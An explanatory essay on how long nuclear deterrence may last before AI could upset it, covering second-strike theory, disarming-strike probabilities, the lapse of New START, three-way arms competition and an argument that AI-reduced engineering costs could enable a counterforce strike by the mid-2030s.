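# How long nuclear deterrence has before artificial intelligence could upset it, and which arrangements are weakest

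## How nuclear retaliation deters and what a tipping point would be

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. A government that expects to lose its own cities in retaliation has little to gain from striking first, however much damage it could do. When two rivals can each devastate the other even after absorbing an attack, strategists call this mutual assured destruction.

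Artificial intelligence here mainly means machine-learning software that finds patterns in large amounts of data. It could help a state find an enemy's hidden weapons, break into the networks that carry orders, or sort the sensor readings a leader uses to judge whether missiles are on their way. Analysts disagree about whether any of this would upset deterrence, and how soon.

Nuclear states compete with and coerce one another, but the threat of retaliation limits how far they can go. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this limit in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy said that contests between nuclear powers depend less on wealth or weapon counts than on which side will take the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has little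 leverage over Russia on matters that Russia considers vital. If AI removed the threat of retaliation, it would also remove this limit on coercion, even if nobody fired a weapon.

### Why survivors matter more than totals

The classic statement of the problem is *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), by Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation. He disputed a journalist's claim that ten old bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of a direct hit, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack aimed at it. Ten bombs would do terrible damage if they reached their targets, but almost none of these would. Deterrence therefore depends on a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with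 unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack.

To deter an attack, a retaliatory force must clear all six hurdles that Wohlstetter listed. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets despite any shelters.

States protect their nuclear weapons in different ways. Silos are hardened underground shafts that each hold one land-based missile. Enemies know where they are, so the missiles depend on the silo's strength and on being launched quickly. Mobile launchers are vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles, and they survive by moving and hiding. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not. Missile submarines are nuclear-powered, carry nuclear ballistic missiles and can stay submerged for months. Most specialists consider them the hardest to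 find. Bombers need airfields, but they can take off on an alarm and, unlike missiles, turn back if it proves false.

Launch on warning means firing in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. It gets silo missiles away before they can be hit, but a land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and somebody has to judge within that time whether the sensors are right. Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack, support the decision and transmit the order. Lalwani put the American version at more than 150 separate systems, while an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives a figure of more than 250.

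None of these protections is permanent. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), group them as hardening, concealment and redundancy. They argue that technology is weakening hardening and concealment, while shrinking arsenals reduce redundancy. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017, because the missiles had become more accurate.

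A state that is confident enough of its own weapons would survive an attack also feels less pressure to strike first. Strategic stability is a condition in which no side feels that pressure, even in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, points out that war remains possible under this condition, but only as a deliberate choice. A leader who fears losing the arsenal by waiting may strike or loosen controls without wanting a war.

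### Three ways to defeat retaliation

An attacker can try to destroy the forces, cut the command links, or intercept whatever survives.

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear forces and their command, not its cities. To succeed completely, the attacker would have to find every missile submarine and mobile launcher and hit every silo, all within minutes and before the victim could launch on warning.

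Cutting the command links would leave the weapons intact but without orders, and states have prepared for this. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could still retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack on command networks would more plausibly delay retaliation than prevent it.

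Missile defence intercepts retaliating missiles, and its strength affects how well the other two methods have to work. Pimpale (2026) observes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the stronger the defence, the less thorough the first strike has to be. A defence that a full arsenal would overwhelm might be able to stop the few missiles that survive a first strike.

A disarming strike is a first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate with unacceptable damage. This definition depends heavily on what counts as "unacceptable", which engineers cannot settle. Many academic theorists hold that if a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal got through, the attacker would have gained nothing worth having. Supporters of "damage limitation", long an aim of American policy, answer that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Wohlstetter tended towards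 this view in 1958, noting that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a study from NIDS, Japan's defence research institute, describes optimists at the other end of the debate, who argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly.

### Fifty hidden weapons

Suppose a state hides 50 weapons, and an attacker has probability *p* of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is *p*⁵⁰. Missile defence analysts use the same formula for the defender. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) gives the chance of stopping every warhead in an attack as the chance of stopping one, raised to the power of the number of warheads.

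| Chance of destroying each weapon (*p*) | Average survivors out of 50 | Chance that none of 50 survives | Chance that none of 100 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95% | 90% |

An attacker who raised the chance of destroying each weapon from 50% to 90% would have made an enormous gain by ordinary military standards, but would still fail to disarm the victim 199 times in 200. Going from 95% to 99% would then raise the chance of complete success from 8% to 61%. There could therefore be a sharp threshold, where years of steady progress in sensors and accuracy leave the strategic position almost unchanged and a little more of the same progress overturns it.

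Doubling the arsenal helps the defender a lot when *p* is 0.99 but very little when it is 0.999. At 0.999, the defender would need more than 2,500 hidden weapons to bring the attacker's chance of success back down to 8%.

But a threshold that is sharp in *p* can still take years to cross. Going from 0.95 to 0.999 means cutting the failure rate fifty-fold, from one in 20 to one in 1,000. An attacker who managed to halve its failures every two years would need about eleven years, even if the defender did nothing in the meantime. The threshold also depends on how much damage the attacker will tolerate. At *p* = 0.95, the chance that no more than two weapons survive is 54%, so an attacker able to intercept two weapons, or willing to be hit by them, has much better odds than the 8% in the table.

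These calculations assume that trials are independent. An appendix to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), a study of American missile defence, explains that every trial must have the same chance of success and no outcome can affect the next. Real arsenals routinely violate this condition because weapons share networks, bases, parts and software. In October 2010 a fault in what was probably a single piece of communications hardware cut off 50 missiles in Wyoming, a ninth of America's land-based missiles, from their launch centres for 45 minutes, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). Officials said that backup systems could still have fired them, so the incident shows both how many weapons one fault can affect and why planners pay for backups.

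Suppose the average chance of destroying each weapon stays at 0.95, but all 50 depend on one network with no backup, so that an attack disables either all of them or none. The chance of complete success is now 95% instead of 8%. In the other 5% of cases, the attacker faces all 50 weapons. Keeping every weapon at a single base, or having one flaw in code that every launcher runs, would have the same effect. The average number of surviving weapons doesn't reveal this difference, because it is 2.5 with or without the shared network.

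Shared errors can ruin the attacker's plan just as thoroughly. Wilkening calls them common mode failures. If a missile defence never tracks a warhead, or mistakes it for a decoy, firing more interceptors at it achieves nothing. The same is true of a disarming strike. A second warhead aimed at a place the launcher has already left adds nothing to the first, so the chance of destroying a weapon can't exceed the chance of finding it. And if there is a one-in-ten chance that a single error, such as decoys fooling a sensor network, spoils the whole operation, the chance of complete success is at most 90%, however good the missiles are.

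Such flaws can stay hidden until conditions become demanding. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes a battery problem, apparently shared by all American interceptors of two types, that was discovered only in a harder test than those before it. Nobody can run that kind of test on a disarming strike, so an attacker would be risking its cities on an estimate of *p*. Such estimates have proved too high in wartime. Wilkening puts the success rate of Patriot interceptors in the 1991 Gulf War at between 9% and 25%, possibly lower, which is far below what engineers had expected.

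### Capability, belief and delegation

Talk of a "tipping point" for AI and nuclear weapons can refer to three different events.

The capability tipping point is the point at which a state could actually carry out a disarming strike. It depends on physics, engineering and the victim's countermeasures. In the example, it arrives when *p*, after accounting for shared failures, is high enough to limit the damage from retaliation to what the attacker will accept.

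The belief tipping point comes when leaders think, rightly or wrongly, that a rival can disarm them or soon will be able to, and change alert levels or arsenals in response. Pimpale expects that governments that fear for their deterrent would build more weapons, shorten decision times and rely more on launch on warning, well before anyone had finished the systems they feared. Leaders could also fail to recognise a real threat for some time, because, as Winter-Levy notes, a sudden improvement in how a state analyses intelligence it already collects might be invisible from outside. When the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb, Western aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington doubted the result. According to the Modern War Institute essay, there is unlikely to be an equivalent way to detect a breakthrough in AI.

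The delegation tipping point is reached when machines shape warning and options so much that human control is nominal. This can happen even if no arsenal is vulnerable and no computer has the authority to launch. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* describes a future in which people keep the final decision while software assesses the enemy's intentions and narrows the list of responses. People would then have a smaller role than a human "in the loop" has traditionally meant. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, the phrase covered people who checked and analysed warning-system reports, as well as people who took the launch decision.

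AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that this fear is misplaced because political leaders would never surrender the most important decision of their lives to a machine, or follow one against their own judgement. The argument is persuasive about a formal handover but weaker against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. A leader influenced by this bias would not feel that they had surrendered the decision.

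These points can arrive years apart and in any order, and one can cause another. The article in the *Texas National Security Review* argues that states confident in their second strike have little reason to take risks with AI in nuclear systems, while states that fear for theirs may turn to launch on warning or authorise commanders in advance to fire. If so, a false belief about capability could hasten delegation even if a disarming strike was never possible.

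Much of the disagreement about "the window" comes from treating these events as one. Pimpale's mid-2030s date concerns capability. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* expects AI to enter command systems "over the next decade", which would be a step towards delegation but might turn out harmless. Both forecasts span about a decade, but evidence that submarines will stay hidden would count against only Pimpale's. The claim to be tested is that roughly a decade remains, counting from 2026, before AI upsets nuclear deterrence, and it has to be tested separately for capability, belief and delegation.

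## The view that deterrence is weakening for political reasons first

Some analysts think that governments are already weakening nuclear deterrence and that AI will mainly add to the damage. Treaties have lapsed, arsenals are growing and allies doubt American promises, while AI still seems to play only a supporting role in nuclear forces.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for nuclear limits, makes this case in the group's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He starts with the United States, Russia and China upgrading their arsenals before turning to AI. He expects AI to shorten the time for judgement, narrow the options commanders see and expose leaders under stress to automation bias. These effects would do most harm in a crisis between governments that are arming quickly and hardly talking. Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea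 Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker start similarly in *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They argue that China's build-up has turned a two-power nuclear order into a more volatile three-power one, just as military uses of AI are spreading. All of these writers still consider AI important, and Kimball thinks self-improving systems would raise the risk of catastrophe further.

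Public information about AI in nuclear forces fits this order of events. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces*, write that AI now contributes to many command systems. They assume it mostly does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance and running training simulators, and stays out of targeting and launch decisions. Secrecy prevents them from confirming this, whereas the political changes are much easier to document.

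### What ended with New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could have 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use, so that neither could expand its deployed force quickly. The treaty did not limit shorter-range "tactical" weapons.

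The treaty also let each side inspect the other up to 18 times a year, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) notes. The two governments exchanged data on their forces, notified each other of changes and discussed disputes in a joint commission. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other monitoring equipment, a pledge that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* lists among the losses.

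Much of the verification had stopped years before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation and stopped the data exchanges, and the United States responded in kind. Both governments said they would still keep to the numerical limits. The State Department found no large-scale Russian breach, although it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The treaty's expiry then ended the legal limits, the commission and the pledge on monitoring.

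Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. His officials object to the old treaty's scope. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno calls a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate", because it would leave out China's build-up and Russia's tactical weapons.

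As of December 2026, nothing has replaced the limits. Russian and American negotiators agreed in February that talks should start soon, and the two militaries reopened a high-level channel that had been closed since 2021. But in late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Their declaration repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). It contains no limits, and the leaders set no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

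Some older safeguards still work. The United States and Russia continue to warn each other before certain missile launches, and each runs a crisis-communication centre around the clock. China has a launch-notification agreement with Russia but none with the United States. *From declaration to feasibility* (European Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) notes that China voluntarily notified Washington before missile tests in 2024 and 2026. It suggests a three-way notification agreement as a realistic first step.

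### More warheads and less information

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, about 9,745 were available for use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Part of the rise came from a revised estimate of Russia's stockpile. The table counts usable warheads, not retired ones awaiting dismantlement. Its American and British figures come from *Три в уме*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that gives SIPRI's numbers for the largest arsenals.

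| State | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | Replacing Soviet-era missiles, with long delays |
| United States | 3,700 | Replacing missiles, submarines and bombers, with long delays |
| China | 620 | Up from about 600 in a year, and still growing |
| France | 290 | Plans imply a larger stockpile |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Government has raised the ceiling to 260 |
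| India | 190 | Growing slowly |
| Pakistan | 170 | Stable in 2025, likely to grow |
| Israel | 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | 60 | Has material for at least 90 |

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* (2026), which also gives an estimate of about 410 for 2023. The estimated total rose to 600 over the next two years, or by about 95 warheads a year. SIPRI's estimate then rose by only 20 in 2025, to 620, so China would have to return to the earlier pace to reach 1,000 by January 2030. One slow year may mean little, since outsiders infer these totals from missiles, bases and the material that could be used to make warheads.

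The number of Chinese launchers has grown faster than the number of warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Most Chinese warheads remain in storage, with perhaps 34 deployed. A rival that can see the silos but not their contents may plan as if all of them were loaded.

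The United States and Russia could expand sooner, because both hold warheads in reserve. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that the United States could load weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. It could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months and, more slowly, raise its land-based force from 400 warheads to at most 800. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, though the Federation considers this highly unlikely.

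Each side will also know less about what the other is doing. In WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, says the treaty's "whole value" lay in predictability. American intelligence can still watch Russian forces without the treaty, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) warns in a fact sheet that losing both the shared data and the commission makes worst-case planning more likely.

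### Why three rivals are harder to balance than two

Suppose every nuclear weapon sits alone in a silo, an attacker needs two warheads to destroy each weapon, and a state feels safe if 750 of its weapons would survive an attack.

With two rivals, 1,500 weapons each is enough for deterrence. If one side fires all its weapons, it destroys 750 of the other's and leaves 750. Both sides feel safe under the same limit, and they can write it into a treaty.

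Now suppose three states, A, B and C, have 1,500 weapons each, and each plans for a joint attack by the other two. The attackers have 3,000 warheads between them, enough to destroy all 1,500 of the victim's weapons. If A builds up to 2,250 so that 750 would again survive, B faces 3,750 warheads and needs 2,625 weapons. C then faces 4,875 warheads and needs nearly 3,200. A's 2,250 are then no longer enough.

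Setting the same limit for all three states does not solve this. If each has *N* weapons, any two can together fire 2*N* warheads at the third and destroy all *N* of its weapons, whether *N* is 1,500 or 15,000. If there were only two rivals, half of the victim's weapons would always survive.

Real governments argue about totals in a similar way. The United States can point out that Russia and China together have 5,020 usable warheads to its 3,700. Russia wants to count British and French weapons with American ones, which gives 4,215 against its own 4,400. Britain and France both plan increases. China points to the 3,700 American warheads against its own 620 and sees no reason to accept limits yet. If three states each insisted on matching the combined total of the other two, at most one could succeed.

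The example makes two pessimistic assumptions. The first is that two rivals would attack together, which would require extraordinary trust between governments risking their own destruction. But even if the rivals did not cooperate, a planner might worry that a war with one would leave too few weapons to deter the other. The second is that attackers can find every weapon. If each state had 750 warheads on submarines that nobody could find, each would feel safe however many warheads its rivals built. Three-way deterrence can therefore be stable as long as enough weapons stay hidden. AI could turn a political problem into a military one by improving detection, which would make the number of warheads each state has matter more.

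### Testing, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the allies

The moratorium on nuclear tests is also under strain. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 has 179 parties but has never taken effect, because 44 specific countries must ratify it first. Nine of them have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States and China signed but never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Restraint by the largest powers has therefore been voluntary, and it has worked well. Of more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades.

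At the end of October 2025 Trump said that the United States would test nuclear weapons for the first time since 1992, to be on equal terms with Russia and China. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that he accused both countries of testing in secret. Both deny it. In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said that Russia was still observing its own moratorium but would respond to an American test, according to *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026) by Noticias Latam, a Russian state outlet. A new test could persuade rivals that restraint was over and set off a series of tests, even though it would not make anybody's missiles easier to destroy.

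The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, aims to stop nuclear weapons spreading and commits its members to pursue disarmament. At their review conference in New York in spring 2026, members failed to agree on a final document for the third time running. The last agreed text dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Negotiators had already removed a direct call for Russia and the United States to start talks on a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). They had also dropped a reference to Iran's non-compliance and any mention of removing nuclear weapons from the Korean Peninsula.

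Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran and notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The deadlock is weaker evidence of decline than the end of New START, because the NPT remains in force and its members have failed to agree before. It matters more if states without nuclear weapons start to reconsider their position.

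American allies are the states most likely to face that choice. Extended deterrence is a nuclear state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. To keep it, an American president might have to risk American cities for Warsaw or Seoul, so the promise depends heavily on whether allies and enemies believe the president would. Kristensen and Korda describe significant concern in 2025 about the reliability of Britain's nuclear partnership with the United States, mainly because Trump's second administration was unpredictable. The Shenzhen summit touched on another European fear, that Washington might trade concessions on Ukraine for arms control with Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations calls this fear "seemingly well-founded".

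Britain and France have responded differently. Britain plans to buy 12 American F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement, under which allied aircraft can carry American bombs. This would give Britain a second way to deliver nuclear weapons from the early 2030s, but make it more reliant on the United States. France, which controls its own arsenal, plans to bring nuclear-armed aircraft back to a base in eastern France, with two more squadrons by 2035.

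East Asian governments had already responded to earlier doubts by seeking a greater say in American planning. Under the Washington Declaration of 2023, South Korea and the United States created a Nuclear Consultative Group, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan and the United States agreed guidelines on extended deterrence in 2024. In repeated opinion polls, most South Koreans have favoured their country having its own nuclear weapons, so consultation may not be enough to prevent South Korea from seeking them if confidence in Washington falls further.

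### Whether deterrence needs the treaties

Deterrence has survived without arms control before. No treaty limited American and Soviet arsenals until 1972. The Senate never ratified the later SALT II agreement, and START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, never took effect. After START I ended in 2009, more than a year passed before New START came into force, and only a thinly monitored treaty applied in the meantime.

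These precedents offer limited reassurance. The years before 1972 included the Cuban missile crisis, so the absence of nuclear war then does not show that the risk was low. In the gap after 2009, the United States and Russia were working on a replacement treaty. As of 2026, they have not begun formal negotiations, and Russia says it won't discuss arms control separately from the rest of the relationship. China suspended its arms control talks with the United States in 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan.

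A more serious objection is that the end of a treaty does not make a submarine easier to find. More weapons may even make retaliation more certain, given Lieber and Press's point about redundancy and the earlier example of hidden weapons. China's expansion may be stabilising in this respect. Kristensen and Korda think its deployments and the warning system it is developing are probably meant to strengthen its second strike.

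Where the extra warheads go matters, though. Suppose again that destroying a silo takes two warheads. If the missile inside carries three warheads rather than one, the attacker destroys three with the same two, and striking first becomes more attractive. About half of America's 400 silo missiles could carry three warheads instead of one. Extra warheads on hidden submarines tempt an attacker much less, but they add to what a rival thinks it must prepare for. How a state plans to use its missiles matters too. China is moving towards keeping some silo missiles ready for rapid launch, which brings a risk from false alarms.

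Industry also limits how fast a new arms race could go. America's new land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed more tests than it has passed. Both countries could still load warheads they already own onto existing missiles, but these delays make a rapid build-up of new forces unlikely.

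There is therefore strong evidence that the arrangements around deterrence have weakened, but much thinner evidence that retaliation itself has become less certain. This supports the political view more strongly on the belief tipping point than on the capability tipping point. Leaders who can no longer check a rival's forces may change alert levels or build more weapons, even if their own arsenals are as safe as before.

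### A clock set by politics

If this view is right, progress in AI may be the wrong basis for estimating how long deterrence will last. Governments could load nuclear weapons onto bombers within weeks and onto submarines within months. China could pass 1,000 warheads by about 2030. An ally might decide to build its own bomb after an election or a war. Any of these could happen well before the mid-2030s, even if AI does not improve.

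Political trends can also reverse quickly. Washington and Moscow could agree to observe the old limits again without designing or building anything. The European Council on Foreign Relations considers a three-way limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers possible, because China would probably stay below it even with every launcher loaded. Such a deal would be fragile without verification, and it would not satisfy a planner who expects the other two countries to attack together. But it would show that governments can choose to reverse the trend, which makes it hard to estimate how many years deterrence has before politics upsets it.

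AI would add to the pressure partly because governments chose to use it that way. The Federation of American Scientists expects the United States and Russia to invest more in weapons, AI, cyber capabilities and missile defence now that the limits have gone. A government that trusts its rival less may also want faster warning and faster options, which would bring the delegation tipping point closer. In that case, a new agreement on weapons could slow the military use of AI even if it did not cover software.

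But arms control would not solve every problem. Suppose the three largest nuclear powers agreed in 2027 to keep only 500 warheads each, and an AI breakthrough later made it possible to find submarines and mobile launchers. The treaty would have improved relations and reduced worst-case planning, but an attacker would also have fewer targets to find.

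## The view that an AI lead could make a disarming strike possible by the mid-2030s

Political decisions can weaken deterrence quickly, but they don't give any state the means to disarm a rival. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that AI could. He thinks cost has ruled out disarming strikes so far. An attacker would need huge numbers of satellites, interceptors and missiles, which engineers broadly know how to build but no government could afford. By the mid-2030s, he argues, AI could do most of the engineering and office work and cut the cost to about a tenth. A state with a large lead in AI could then build these systems faster than its rival could adapt.

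Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, assumes AI that can do almost all routine office work and most programming. These systems would work around the clock and share what they know, but the forecast doesn't depend on superintelligence or better robots.

### Six requirements and a price

In Pimpale's account, an attacker must meet six requirements at once. Five are military: preventing launch on warning, destroying the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercepting whatever survives. The sixth is overcoming the nuclear taboo, leaders' deep reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. He thinks more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which some governments might accept. But that estimate assumes the strike works, and the attacker would lose cities if one submarine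 survived and its missiles got through.

He uses the cost-exchange ratio to explain why missile defence has been at a disadvantage. This ratio is the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence spends $10 for every $1 spent on missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defence would spend only 10 cents.

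That example needs a hundredfold cut in the interceptor's price, though, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The defence may also need more than one interceptor per warhead. Current American interceptors have about a 55% chance of stopping a warhead, so it would take four independent shots to raise the chance to 96%. At $1 million each, the defence would still spend $4 for every $1 the attacker spends.

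The ratio is much worse for missiles fired in quick succession from one place, as from a submarine, because most orbiting interceptors are too far away at any given moment. Pimpale estimates that if stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors, stopping ten from the same spot takes 100,000. He puts the cost of that constellation at about $20 billion, or $2 billion per missile. Even if each submarine missile cost $100 million, the attacker would have to spend 20 times that to counter each additional one. Missiles fired from elsewhere would not add to this cost, because the same constellation covers the whole world, and cheap ground-based interceptors would stop some of the missiles. His case therefore depends on the first strike leaving very few weapons to intercept.

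His scenario runs from 2032 to 2038, with either the United States or China in the lead and Russia only as a possible victim. He estimates that breakout, the time from gaining a sufficient lead to being able to disarm a rival, would take two to five years. A state that gained that lead in 2032 would be ready between 2034 and 2037, and one that gained it in 2038 would be ready between 2040 and 2043. He therefore expects the AI to be good enough in the mid-2030s, but the strike itself might not be possible until about 2040.

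### Where the argument comes from

American planners have thought themselves close to a disarming strike before. Pimpale describes a secret 1983 government study which found that, under generous assumptions, a new and more accurate missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press took up the question again in 2006, eleven years before their study of hardening and concealment. Building on their argument, *AI and ISR*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once a state could find launchers and submarines with reasonable confidence, its rivals would have to plan for a first strike even if it never intended one. The essay also gives the critics' reply that hiders have usually adapted faster than hunters.

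Pimpale combines this work with the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", which comes from writers on AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of the term: a lead, in technology and other areas, large enough for complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI improved explosively, and that the military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that the American government will use self-improving AI to automate military research and leap years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says a "wonder weapon" that could overwhelm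 any enemy system is possible.

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that much thinking on AI policy assumes a big enough lead would bring this kind of power, and tries to explain how it would. The mechanism it proposes, cheaper engineering, is more modest than a wonder weapon and has the advantage that outsiders can compare it with what companies actually spend.

### How much of the cost is office work

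Pimpale's main evidence comes from the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending. Finance, legal work, sales and other overheads take another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% goes to producing what they sell, which covers technicians, materials, bought-in parts and some engineers.

If AI did all the research and overhead work for free, the companies would still have to pay 31% to 51% of their present costs, so the total would fall by a factor of two or three. To reduce the total tenfold, they would also have to cut production costs by 68% to 80%.

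Pimpale replies that production costs also include a lot of office work. A star tracker, the instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and testing, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. Military products also need extra documentation and staff with security clearances, so he expects even larger savings there.

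Cheaper design lowers prices most for equipment that companies make in small numbers. A disarming strike would need mass production, which already spreads the cost of design. If an interceptor costs $1 billion to design, that adds $10 million to the cost of each one when the maker builds 100, but only $10,000 when it builds 100,000. If AI made design free, the larger programme would cost $1 billion less to start, but each interceptor would cost only $10,000 less. Its price would then depend almost entirely on materials, factories and labour.

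Pimpale also cites a 2021 index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and co-authors, which puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. This ranking is a reason to expect AI to change the industry, but it does not measure how far costs would fall.

Some of the saving that Pimpale forecasts for ground-based interceptors may have little to do with AI. An American interceptor cost about $70 million in 2011, and he expects the price to fall to about $3 million. But he suspects that a company like SpaceX could already build one without AI-driven research for perhaps a quarter of the old price, or about $17 million. AI would then account for roughly a sixfold saving. Each interceptor also sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials. Including the silo, the total falls from $91 million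 to $24 million, less than a fourfold saving, although the attacker could save more by putting several interceptors in one battery.

On this evidence, a saving by a factor of two to six is easier to defend than a factor of ten. That would still change military spending enormously, but it would not reverse the cost-exchange ratio in Pimpale's own example.

### Testing, rockets and factories

Faster design also wouldn't shorten the testing and construction stages of a weapons programme. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took. If a programme needed six years for design and paperwork and four for testing and construction, it would still take four years even if AI cut the first six to nothing.

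Pimpale accepts this. He expects better AI to eventually stop helping military research, because people can't run experiments fast enough to supply it with results. He also doubts that AI can easily take over what factory workers know, since they learn much of it on the job and seldom write it down. He considers mass production the largest technical uncertainty in both missile defence and the search for submarines.

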